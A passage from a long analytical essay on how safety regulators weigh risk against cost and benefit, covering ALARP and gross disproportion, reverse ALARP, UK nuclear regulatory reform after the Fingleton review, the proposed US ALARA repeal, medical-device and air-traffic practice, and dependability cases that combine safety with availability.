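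Some economists would object that the test requires too much safety. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is justified only if its benefit exceeds its cost, which amounts to a factor of 1. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this apparent conflict in *ALARP*. At a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £25 million to prevent one expected death when the same money might prevent more deaths elsewhere, as the comparison of railway and road spending after Hatfield suggested. The reply is that the money would not go elsewhere, because an operator excused from spending £5 million on its reactor has no obligation to spend it on road safety.

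Other critics think the test requires too little, because it puts a price on life. UKOPA currently values preventing one death at about £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million adjusted for inflation. The figure represents what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £25 to reduce their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2.5 million to prevent one death.

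The resulting sums can still look shockingly small. HSE's checklist gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Over the plant's 25 years, the expected harm comes to £9,283 at 2003 values. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company need spend no more than about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. Three hours of lost production would cost more than that at the power station's rate of £0.8 million a day.

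A company that refuses a £5 million measure has put an upper limit on the value of the lives at stake, even if it declines to state a figure. Stating one at least lets other people challenge it. But the calculation still doesn't show that the owner keeps the profit from five days of generation while the neighbours bear the risk. The disproportion factor gives more weight to the neighbours' side, but applying it doesn't require their consent.

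Uncertain inputs are a bigger practical problem. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn circular, warned that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the outage example, a tenfold error in the accident frequency means the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.25, where the measure costs much less than the benefit it brings, to 25, where no regulator would insist on it.

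HSE puts the burden of uncertainty on the operator. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure. The ratio of 2.5 exceeds a factor of 2 by only a quarter, so an operator relying on it would have to show that its inputs were already cautious. Even the inflated ratio of 12.5 would not be convincing against a factor of 10. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) goes further where the evidence is poor and the possible harm severe, recommending that companies replace doubtful estimates with pessimistic ones, even if this leads them to install something whose cost appears grossly disproportionate.

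The operator also controls most of the figures. It knows how long the work will take and what a day's output is worth, and it draws up the list of options. HSE tells inspectors to challenge costs that look excessive, and the law puts the burden of proof on the operator. These safeguards work fairly well against inflated figures, because an inspector can compare the claimed 30 days with the station's outage plan. They work less well when a measure is missing from the safety case, because there is no ratio to check and the inspector has to know enough about the plant to think of the measure.

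### Reverse ALARP and the last years of a plant

Operators can also use the calculation to justify giving up protection they already have. Suppose a fire pump on an offshore platform costs £600,000 and prevents £10,000 of expected harm a year. When the platform was new and had 25 years left to run, the pump's benefit was £250,000. The cost was 2.4 times the benefit, so at a factor of 10 the owner had to install the pump. If it breaks down three years before the platform is due to close, a replacement would prevent only £30,000 of harm, and its cost would be 20 times the benefit. On these figures, the owner could leave the pump broken.

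Engineers call this reasoning "reverse ALARP". Oil & Gas UK rejects it, although the operators it represented would save money by using it. In its view, the original decision to install the pump shows that having one is good practice, so the owner has to repair or replace it. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* also lists reverse ALARP as a pitfall. More generally, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* explains that HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides.

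The rule is not entirely consistent with the test it protects. Two identical platforms with three years left might pose the same danger, yet only the owner of the one that once had a pump must spend £600,000. A better defence of the rule is that if a short remaining life excused repairs, owners would have an incentive to neglect safeguards, because the argument for leaving them broken would grow stronger every year.

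Removing protection is legitimate if the danger has gone. That argument is about the hazard, unlike the one about the fire pump, which was only about time. Oil & Gas UK describes an unmanned platform whose wells produced more water and less gas as they aged. The operator had taken some equipment out of use but was still maintaining the original deluge system, which sprays water on fires. An analysis based on experimental results and covering every production scenario, including start-up, showed that some areas no longer contained enough flammable material for the system to be useful. The operator could remove it from those areas, and workers would make fewer trips to the platform to maintain it.

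ONR accepts arguments from a short remaining life for new improvements, as opposed to existing protection. The closing date must be irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away, and the risk must stay below the upper limit. The dutyholder must also keep monitoring the plant and update its ALARP argument with current data. Closure within ten years does not automatically exempt the operator from making an improvement. In the outage example, the measure prevents £100,000 of harm a year, so at a factor of 10 the operator must fit it if the station has at least five years left.

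The condition about the closing date matters because owners tend to extend the lives of profitable plants. Between 2023 and 2025, EDF delayed the planned closure of its Hartlepool nuclear power station three times, moving it from 2024 to 2028 in total. An owner that skipped an improvement in 2022 because only two years remained would have run the plant without it for six years.

### Running on with broken equipment

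A similar problem arises when equipment fails between outages. Suppose one of the station's cooling pumps breaks down and the repair needs a three-day shutdown, at a cost of £2.4 million in lost profit. The operator could instead repair it during the next planned outage, 60 days away, without losing extra production. Running without the pump raises the chance of the £1 billion accident by 1 in 2,000 a year, which over 60 days amounts to about £82,000 of expected harm. Shutting down now would cost about 29 times that, so the operator can wait even at a factor of 10.

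Now suppose the planned outage repeatedly slips by 60 days, and the operator redoes the calculation each time and gets the same answer. After six periods, almost a year, the expected harm totals £493,000. If the operator had considered the whole year at the start, the ratio would have been 4.9 and it would have had to stop for the repair. HSE tells dutyholders to look at the full picture of a risk and not at "a slice of time", which rules out this kind of repeated postponement.

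ONR also expects the dutyholder to monitor the plant more closely during the period of raised risk, have a way to recover if conditions worsen, and consider temporary emergency arrangements. For the broken pump, this might mean hiring a mobile pump and agreeing in advance which further fault would force a shutdown. These precautions cost far less than three days of lost output, so the operator would find it hard to argue that they are grossly disproportionate.

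### Rules that leave cost out

Some legal duties apply regardless of cost. British regulations limit an adult worker's radiation dose to 20 millisieverts in a calendar year. If a welder has received 19 by November, the station cannot give that welder a job that would add 3 more before January, however much each day of delay costs. The one-in-a-billion certification target for airliners likewise makes no exception for an airline's lost revenue.

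A fixed limit is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a dose record without knowing the price of electricity. But it gives an operator who already meets it no reason to improve. The station could also comply by sharing the job among three welders, who would receive 1 millisievert each. That protects the first welder but leaves the total dose the same. British law therefore imposes the dose limit and the ALARP duty together, so the station should also consider shielding or a remotely operated tool.

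European states have disagreed about whether the legal definition of an employer's safety duty should include cost. According to HSE, some states make the duty absolute and let the courts apply proportionality afterwards. The European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", and lost in 2007. ETUI-REHS, a trade union research institute, criticised Britain's defence of the clause, citing a case in which an employer escaped liability because its workers had not followed instructions. The difference may be smaller in practice than in wording, since judges in both systems can consider what was proportionate. But under the British rule the employer must weigh the cost before anyone is hurt, and an inspector can ask to see the result.

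French railways have used the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. Because the comparison is of overall safety, designers may accept more risk from one hazard if they reduce the risk from another by at least as much. The operator cannot argue that matching the existing system's safety would cost too much, but it does not have to improve on it, even when doing so would be very cheap.

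Production can still affect the result through the unit of comparison. Suppose an old line carries 10 million passengers a year and has one fatal accident every ten years. Its replacement carries 20 million and has one every five years. The new line is as safe per journey as the old one, so it meets the rule, but it has twice as many fatal accidents per year. A safety case under this rule has to state which unit it uses, because a per-journey comparison allows more accidents as traffic grows.

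## Where the benefits of operating are counted, and by whom

The test of gross disproportion includes the cost of a safety measure but not the benefit of the activity, although both can take the form of lost electricity. If an operator stops a 1,000-megawatt nuclear station to fit a safety measure, it can count its lost profit, which was £0.8 million a day in the earlier example. Its customers may lose far more. A 2013 study for the British government and the energy regulator Ofgem put the value of electricity to households and small businesses at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour at a winter weekday peak. At that value, if the shutdown causes power cuts equal to the station's full output for four hours, customers lose about £68 million. The test excludes this loss because it falls outside the operator's accounts.

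The test also does not determine whether the electricity is worth the risk that remains after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure. Four fields answer that question at different points.

| Field | Benefit that counts | Who weighs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Better health | The manufacturer, then the regulator | At the approval of each device, and again if a defect appears |
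| Nuclear power | Net benefit to society from a type of reactor | The government | Before the regulator licenses the first one |
| Air traffic | Room for more flights | The air traffic service and its regulator | At each change to the system |
| Driverless cars | Fewer injuries than human drivers cause | The maker and the approval authority | Before the cars enter service, and from then on |

### Medicine: inside the approval

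Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers consider benefits late in the process. They first decide how much risk is acceptable and reduce each risk through design, protective features and warnings. If a risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, they may examine the clinical evidence to see whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. If not, they can change the device or narrow its intended use. The 2019 edition defines a benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health, so the manufacturer's sales do not count.

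US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. In guidance from 2019, the FDA lists the factors its reviewers consider, including the size and duration of the benefit, the severity of the harm, the alternatives, and how much risk patients say they would accept.

The FDA's approval of the Maestro in January 2015 depended on weighing the device's benefits against its risks. The Maestro is an implant that treats obesity by blocking nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, 157 patients had a working device and 76 had a control device. After a year, patients with the working device had lost 8.5 per cent more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the trial's goal of 10 per cent. The FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 that the company had not shown the device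 to be effective, but 6 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA also had a survey in which some patients said they would accept the risks of an implant for that much weight loss. When it approved the device, the FDA required the company to follow at least 100 patients for five years.

The FDA applies similar reasoning to defective medical devices. Under guidance from 2016, its staff can consider whether patients have an alternative before they take a device off the market, so here a safety regulator weighs availability directly. The FDA can defend this because the patient who runs the risk also gets the benefit and can usually refuse the treatment. That defence doesn't apply in the same way to people who live near a power station.

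### Nuclear power: justified in advance

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) sets out the three principles of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow. The first, called justification, is that nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it produces a net benefit. The second is that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account, and the third is that no individual's dose may exceed the limits. In Britain, a government minister decides whether a whole class or type of practice is justified, and did so for two reactor designs in 2010. The operator's safety case comes later and does not have to show that the country needs the station.

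This leaves someone who answers to Parliament to judge the benefit and lets the regulator concentrate on safety. But the decision covers a type of reactor for decades, and the price of electricity from other sources may change a great deal in that time. The test is also fairly weak, because the ICRP asks only for a positive net benefit and regards the search for the best alternative as beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities.

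Fingleton's review, which the British government commissioned, calls separate justification of new light-water reactors (the most common type) duplicative and recommends ending it. The government chose a milder course in its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It will seek a single early decision that light-water reactors are justified, simplify the process for other types, and consider changing the law if that is not enough. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object, in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), that the reforms never compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The current justification process would not require that comparison either, but it is the only step in the radiation rules where somebody must state the benefits and weigh them against harm to health.

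### Air traffic: a safety gain spent on capacity

Until January 2002, aircraft flying above 29,000 feet over Europe had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters were not accurate enough at that height for a smaller gap. When altimeters improved, the authorities halved the gap to 1,000 feet, which created six new flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. They could have kept the old gap and taken the whole improvement as extra safety. They still had to show that the risk of collision from all vertical errors would stay below five fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

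A fixed limit on accidents per flight becomes too loose as traffic grows. In 2001 Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, set a maximum of 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights with air traffic management as a direct cause. That permits about one accident every four years with 10 million flights a year, and about one every two years with 20 million. Eurocontrol's strategy at the time was to keep the number of such accidents from increasing, so if traffic doubles, the permitted risk per flight has to halve.

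The controllers' task becomes even harder because doubling the number of aircraft in the same airspace roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could come too close. To keep the yearly number of accidents constant, the share of these conflicts that controllers and their equipment miss must fall to a quarter of what it was.

| Flights a year | Permitted accidents per flight | Potential conflicts | Permitted accidents per conflict |
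|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 43 million | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| 20 million | 1 in 87 million | 4 times as many | One quarter |
| 30 million | 1 in 130 million | 9 times as many | One ninth |

SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, began with the goals of tripling capacity and improving safety by a factor of ten. If conflicts between aircraft increase with the square of traffic, three times the traffic would produce nine times as many conflicts, which is close to the factor of ten in the safety goal. The square is only a rough guide, because better spacing and routing can reduce the number of conflicts.

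Capacity enters the safety argument here as the number of flights the system has to handle, and the argument has to show that accidents will not increase despite the extra traffic. Under European Union rules from 2017, an air traffic service normally has to show that a change leaves the system as safe as before. But it may instead argue that future improvements will offset a temporary loss of safety, or that a permanent loss has "other beneficial consequences", provided the change does not create an unacceptable risk. The rules do not limit those consequences to safety, so a service could in principle use shorter delays to justify somewhat more risk, as long as it said it was doing so.

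### Driverless cars: a comparison with human drivers

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed that authorities license automated driving systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. Under this test, only the injuries the cars prevent count as a benefit. Fares and convenience do not, even though they are the main reasons for building the cars.

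The result depends heavily on which drivers the maker chooses for comparison. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30 per cent of American road deaths but drive only a small share of the miles, so a car that causes 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than the average driver is probably more dangerous than a sober driver. The result also depends on whether deaths are counted per mile or in total. If the same car's convenience leads people to travel 30 per cent further, total deaths rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), even though deaths per mile fall.

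Evidence about deaths also takes a long time to collect. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has to cover about 300 million miles without a death before its maker can be 95 per cent confident that it is no worse than human drivers. Makers can compare injury rates much sooner because injuries are more common, but a car might cause fewer minor crashes and more fatal ones.

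A positive balance can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If ten fewer passengers and three more cyclists die than would have with human drivers, the balance is seven lives saved, even though cyclists are worse off. The German commission put the protection of individuals ahead of such totals, so it treated a positive balance as necessary for a licence but did not say that it was sufficient.

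### What the nuclear regulator may weigh

In its October 2025 guide on reasonable practicability, ONR sorts the considerations beyond a dutyholder's own legal compliance into three categories. Inspectors may consider the first, which is the dutyholder's record and cooperation. They may also consider the second, which covers strategic factors such as the wider public interest, the protection of vulnerable groups, and risks on somebody else's site. The third contains national defence, decarbonisation and "keeping the lights on", which ONR believes it has neither the legal authority nor the capability to weigh.

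The line between the second and third groups is unclear. An inspector could perhaps consider a patient on a home ventilator, who belongs to a vulnerable group, but not the electricity shortage that endangered the patient.

ONR's position follows from its licensing powers. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* notes that ONR has discretion to decide which licence conditions are necessary or desirable. That discretion is wide, but it covers how to keep a site safe, not what the electricity is worth. The limit also protects ONR. When *The Times* reported in 2014 that safety rules could be relaxed to keep nuclear stations open, ONR (2014) replied that it was neutral on how much nuclear power contributes to the country's electricity and was not relaxing any safety rules. A regulator with the power to trade safety for supply could not have given that answer,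 and would probably be asked to use that power whenever supplies ran short.

In practice the separation is less complete than the guide suggests. Fingleton notes that regulators have sometimes used the word "trouble", from the legal phrase "money, time or trouble", when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep operating. If they already count the need for electricity as trouble, nobody outside the regulator can see how much weight they give it.

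### The case for letting ministers set the standard

John Fingleton, an economist who once ran Britain's competition authority, published his review in November 2025 with 47 recommendations. He argues that people tolerate a risk because of what they get in return, so deciding which risks are tolerable is partly a judgement about benefits. He concludes that the government should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and regulators should apply the definition, because voters can remove a government that gets this judgement wrong but not an inspector who does. In his account, regulators defined tolerable risk themselves only because ministers had failed to.

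His best evidence is a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, the level below which ONR's existing principles treat the exposure of a site's neighbours as broadly acceptable. The figure follows from two others. The first is a yearly risk of death of one in a million. The second comes from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion, at about 5 per cent per sievert:

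0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

Fingleton says that designers treat a dose of 0.02 mSv a year from a nuclear site as a target, although ONR meant it as the point at which inspectors should stop pressing for further reductions. One transatlantic flight adds about four times as much, 0.08 mSv. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and the average in Cornwall, where radon gas seeps from the ground, is 8.3 mSv. When ONR's predecessor revised the principles in 2006, it lowered the dose figures because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed much, so an industry that reduces its doses can face stricter expectations without new evidence of harm.

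Two of the review's case studies concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which went through British assessment in the 2010s. In one, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation, at considerable expense, and reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the linear model gives a reduction in risk of 1 in 200 million a year for the most exposed person. In the other, some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a rule that limits how high a crane may lift fuel at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and expense.

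These examples are good evidence that the sector spends money on negligible risks, but much weaker evidence that ministers should set the standard. In the fuel pool case, the existing rules led to the right answer, though slowly. In the filter case, the designers chose to add equipment when they could have argued against it, and Fingleton himself blames dutyholders for giving in too easily. He also reports that, under the current system, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by insisting on proportionate earthquake protection.

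The comparison with natural radiation is also weaker than it looks. On the linear model, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 that regulators set for risks an employer imposes on the public. People's existing exposure to such a risk from nature and medicine does not justify a power station adding to it. The comparison mainly persuades people who doubt that the linear model holds at low doses, and Fingleton does not propose abandoning the model.

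Critics objected to the review's starting point before the review was finished. Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argues that the interim report presented contested government policy as fact, such as the claim that nuclear technology is critical to Britain's future. The final report openly takes the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. That is reasonable for a review of regulation, but the review therefore assumes the benefit side of the balance it recommends that ministers strike. It also omits references for its case-study evidence, to protect the people who supplied it, so outsiders cannot easily check the case studies.

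### From the review to the revised principles

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's strategic steer to the nuclear sector* (2025), dated 26 November, Keir Starmer told regulators and dutyholders that time "must be treated as a clear risk factor in its own right". He said that where a further safety measure offers only marginal benefit, they should record that judgement and move on. The steer came with nine principles, written jointly by government, regulators and industry, for applying ALARP and the equivalent environmental test, as ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) explains.

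The steer uses two senses in which time can be a risk. At Sellafield, where old ponds and silos hold decaying nuclear waste, every year of delay prolongs a radiation hazard. Operators can count that hazard in a safety case, and ONR already expects them to compare the risk of cleaning up with the risk of waiting. When a new power station is late, the main result is higher bills and greater dependence on imported fuel. These are real losses, but they are losses of production rather than nuclear safety risks.

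In its full response, published in March 2026, the government promised legislation that would let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work. One passage describes this as an "ability to consider" these factors, while another describes a stronger power, a statutory objective to further them. With only the ability to consider them, an inspector could note that a shutdown would harm the economy and order it anyway, whereas a statutory objective might oblige ONR to show that it had tried to avoid the harm. The list doesn't mention "keeping the lights on", though this would presumably fall under security or growth.

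The government did not go as far as Fingleton proposed on tolerability. He wanted ministers to define the standard and direct ONR to treat risks below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP, unless there were strong reasons not to. The government instead promised an independent expert panel, which was to report by June 2026 and whose advice regulators would "consider and implement as appropriate". It ruled out changes to the legal dose limits and the linear model, but kept the option of further action if the advice did not achieve enough. It also promised to define gross disproportion in law, with the details to be settled by the end of 2026.

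ONR published its draft principles on 27 July, while waiting for the panel's findings. In the consultation document, ONR raises the dose level for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and for employees who do not work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. It renames these figures "regulatory focus levels" so that designers stop treating them as targets. It also tells inspectors not to seek further improvements once a site meets them, though the legal duty to reduce risk still applies.

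This goes a long way towards what Fingleton wanted without any minister setting the standard, which suggests that the regulator could have corrected the figure on its own. But on the linear model, the new figure of 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, five times the one in a million that ONR's draft still uses as the upper limit of "broadly acceptable". ONR bases the new figure on the doses it expects around existing and modern sites and on how accurately doses can be measured. As in 2006, the level has changed but the estimated harm has not.

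According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the final version was due in December, but there was no sign of it by the 5th.

A panel chaired by Lord Vallance, which oversees the reforms, held its first meeting in July, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). The Chancellor had also written to regulators and companies, asking how they would "increase their risk appetite within the law", as a witness described the letter to a UK Parliament committee. The replies appear in World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR says it has created a group to settle disagreements between regulators earlier and supports a proposed commission that would have the final say on disputes. The Environment Agency also supports the reforms but warns that finding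 enough nuclear experts will be critical. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister, but Stirling and Johnstone judge that the policy still stands. They think the cost of maintaining the industrial base for nuclear submarines is a less visible motive for it, and they accuse the government of denying that the reforms involve any trade-off with safety.

### The US proposal to drop "as low as reasonably achievable"

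The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a larger change in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026. The proposed rule would abolish the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, describes ALARA as a 50-year-old standard that makes the industry reduce doses below the legal limits where it can. The proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances. It follows an order by President Trump, whose administration wants more nuclear power for AI data centres.

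ALARA resembles the British duty, except that its test already includes the benefit of operating. Under the NRC's existing definition, licensees must take account of both the cost of improvements and the use of nuclear energy "in the public interest". If the NRC abolishes ALARA, it will remove a rule under which a plant could openly argue that its output justified a dose, and the remaining limits will apply whatever the output is worth.

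Supporters say that the word "reasonably" does not restrain anyone, and that limits alone would be clearer and cheaper to apply. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice pushed companies into ever stricter precautions, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable. The industry also objects to how very small doses are regulated. In World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026), the World Nuclear Association complains of a "double standard", because regulators control tiny doses from planned human activities but ignore those from food, the environment and flights. One answer is that passengers choose to fly and benefit from the journey, whereas people who live near a reactor may have chosen nothing. That is a reason to treat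 the two doses differently, but it hardly justifies spending millions to remove the smaller one.

Opponents think the limits are too high to work without ALARA. Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, argues that existing standards already underestimate the danger and need tightening. A 2023 study in the *BMJ* of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States supports part of this argument. It found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, at least as steeply when the analysis included only workers with low total doses. The study cannot show what happens at 0.02 mSv, where any effect would be far too small to detect.

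The disagreement matters more for workers than for neighbours. The US limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, and on the linear model each year at that dose adds about a 1 in 400 risk of fatal cancer, or about 1 in 40 over ten years. If a £500 shield could halve a worker's dose of 49 mSv, ALARA would require the plant to install it, but the limit alone would not. The case for abolishing ALARA is fairly strong for doses of a few hundredths of a millisievert and weak for doses near the limit. Exempting doses below a set minimum would therefore answer most of its opponents' complaints, with less risk to workers than abolition.

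### A defect found during a winter shortage

Suppose that in early January engineers at a 1,000-megawatt nuclear station find cracks in the emergency cooling pipes. The repair requires a six-week shutdown but could wait until spring. The operator estimates that running with the cracks adds 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an accident that would eventually kill 500 people. Inspectors think the true figure could be ten times higher. Electricity is scarce, and shutting the station down now would create a 5 per cent chance of power cuts that would kill two people.

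| Choice for the six weeks | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Shut down, with a 5 per cent chance of power cuts | 0.1 |
| Shut down, with a 1 per cent chance of power cuts | 0.02 |
| Keep running, on the operator's estimate | 0.006 |
| Keep running, on the inspectors' estimate | 0.06 |

If the chance of power cuts is 5 per cent, keeping the station open leads to fewer expected deaths than closing it, whether the operator or the inspectors are right about the cracks in the pipes. If imports from France reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the option with fewer expected deaths depends on who is right. The decision therefore requires good evidence about the grid as well as the pipes, but nuclear inspectors are experts only on the pipes.

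British rules currently cover only the risk of an accident. Even the operator's estimate of that risk is ten times ONR's boundary of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 people or more. Under its current guide, ONR would normally expect the station to close, though its more lenient draft principles might allow the station to run until a spring repair. The inspector cannot cite the shortage under either document.

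If ONR worked as the FDA does with a faulty device, it would weigh the danger of running the station against the danger of a power shortage in one decision. It might let the station run only in weeks when the grid operator forecast a shortage, much as the FDA can restrict a device to patients who have no alternative. Of the four approaches, this one fits the case best, but people near the station would bear the risk without the choice a patient has.

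The justification decision does not settle whether the reactor should run this winter. A minister decided years ago that this type of reactor brings a net benefit, but assumed that its cooling pipes were sound. Reopening that decision would take longer than the winter.

The European air traffic rules would let the operator run the station now and offset the added risk later. By the operator's estimate, running for six weeks with the cracks adds about 1 in 87,000 to the chance of an accident. An improvement that cut the yearly chance by 2 in a million would offset that in six years. By the inspectors' estimate of the added risk, the same improvement would take 58 years, longer than the station is likely to last. ONR's draft is stricter about averaging risk over time in this way.

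A positive risk balance would compare the station with whatever replaced it. In six weeks the station generates about one terawatt-hour. A 2007 estimate put deaths from the air pollution of European gas-fired power stations at about 2.8 per terawatt-hour, though modern ones are probably cleaner. By that figure, running the cracked reactor would cause far fewer expected deaths than burning gas, with or without a shortage. It would still cause fewer if its yearly chance of a severe accident were 1 in 25, which nobody would accept. The comparison ignores the displaced population, the contaminated land and the concentration of an accident's 500 deaths in one region. The result would also be quite different if imported wind power replaced the station.

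A slower version of this case is under way at Torness, in Scotland. The journalist Rob Edwards (2026) reports in *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running* that EDF has pressed for smaller safety margins so that its reactors, whose graphite cores contain hundreds of cracks, can run until 2030 or 2032. ONR has demanded that EDF justify its understanding of the safety implications. ONR's inspectors lacked confidence in some of EDF's measurements and accused the company of a "trend of under-predicting cracking". In his steer, Starmer warned that Britain's nuclear capacity would fall from about 6 gigawatts to 3 or 4 by 2030, and asked for existing stations to keep running where they are "demonstrably safe". EDF and ONR are arguing only about graphite because, at present, the law does not let them argue about anything else in this dispute.

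If Parliament gives ONR the power to weigh growth and security, the inspectors who question the operator's estimate of the cracks will also have to judge how badly the country needs the station. Outsiders could then find it hard to tell whether ONR had accepted a smaller margin because the evidence had improved or because electricity was short. It would probably be better for ONR to publish its estimate of the risk without regard to the shortage, for the grid operator to publish the chance of power cuts, and for a minister to decide in writing whether the station may run above the usual boundary, and for how long. But the minister would be under pressure to keep the station running, because closing it may bring blame for a blackout within days and an accident will most likely never happen. ONR would therefore need to keep a higher limit on risk that no minister could waive.

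## Putting several goals into one argument

The arrangement suggested for the cracked cooling pipes would spread one decision over three documents. A dependability case would combine all three in a single argument. It has the same form as a safety case but covers several properties of a system, such as safety, availability, security and speed.

### A shuttle bus that brakes too often

Suppose a city's fleet of driverless shuttle buses covers a million kilometres a year. A shuttle brakes hard when its software detects a person in its path. Someone is actually there about 100 times a year, and we assume that each time the software misses that person, a serious injury follows. The software also brakes for plastic bags and shadows. These needless stops delay passengers and occasionally hurt someone, when a standing passenger falls or the car behind hits the bus. Suppose one needless stop in 20,000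 causes a serious injury.

The engineers can choose how confident the software must be before it brakes. They compare three settings against a two-stage design, which slows the bus gently at the first sign of a person and brakes hard only if the detection lasts another 0.3 seconds.

| Design | People missed | Needless stops a year | Serious injuries a year from misses | From needless stops | Total |
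|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 in 500 | 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 1 in 200 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Relaxed | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| Two-stage | 1 in 250 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The operator wants to make two claims. The safety claim is that the braking function leaves no more than one serious injury a year. The availability claim is that it causes no more than 2,000 needless stops a year, or one every 500 kilometres.

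### Why separate claims do not add up

In *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*, Despotou and Kelly explain why the obvious structure for a combined argument fails. That structure puts "the shuttle is acceptably dependable" at the top and, beneath it, "acceptably safe", "acceptably available" and so on, each with its own evidence. Their example has safety, security and speed as the three sub-claims.

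The shuttle example shows the failure in its crudest form. The safety engineers test the sensitive setting and report 0.40 injuries a year, while the operations staff test the relaxed setting and report 100 needless stops. Both sub-claims have good evidence, but neither setting satisfies both. A careful reviewer would notice that the two teams had tested different software.

Despotou and Kelly's objection also applies when everybody tests the same software. The properties affect one another, and the side-by-side structure has no place to record where they compete. No one can decide what is "acceptable" for one property without knowing what must be given up in the others. The operator might accept 2,000 needless stops if protecting pedestrians required them, but not if a better design would halve them without putting anyone at risk. Engineers also measure safety as risk and reliability as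 mean time to failure, and there is no single figure for dependability from which to derive a target for each.

Some conflicts are visible in the specification, where two requirements contradict each other. Others appear only when a designer picks a solution that satisfies one property and damages another. These are easier to miss because no requirement describes them, as when the shuttle brakes at shadows.

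### The trade-off argument

Despotou and Kelly repair the structure by dividing the case into modules, with separate argument and evidence for safety, security and performance. In a further module, the trade-off argument, the developers state which goals conflicted, how they settled the conflict and why. Every other module refers to this argument as part of its context. The claim in the shuttle's safety module is then that the braking is acceptably safe in the design the developers selected in the trade-off argument, rather than in the abstract, and the claim in the availability module must be about the same design.

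The links between modules come from earlier work on aircraft electronics. Many aircraft functions can share one set of computers, and engineers would have to rewrite a single large safety case each time they moved a function to another processor. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) therefore uses "away goals", claims that one module relies on and another proves. If the proof changes, engineers can see which other modules depend on it.

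Bate and Kelly also put several aims under one top claim, that a control system is dependable, easy to upgrade and cheap over its life. They separate primary objectives, which the system has to meet, from secondary ones, which it should meet as well as possible but can miss and still work properly. If safety is a primary objective, success on other goals can't make up for failing to meet it.

Despotou and Kelly (2006), in *An Argument Based Approach for Assessing Design Alternatives and Facilitating Trade-offs*, propose that developers may compromise one goal for another if they can justify that the benefit is greater than the loss, and if the compromised goal stays within an acceptable region. Despotou and Kelly call the result the "least worse acceptable compromise". They base this approach on ALARP, which already trades safety against cost, and extend it to properties such as reliability,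 performance and availability.

### Choosing between the options

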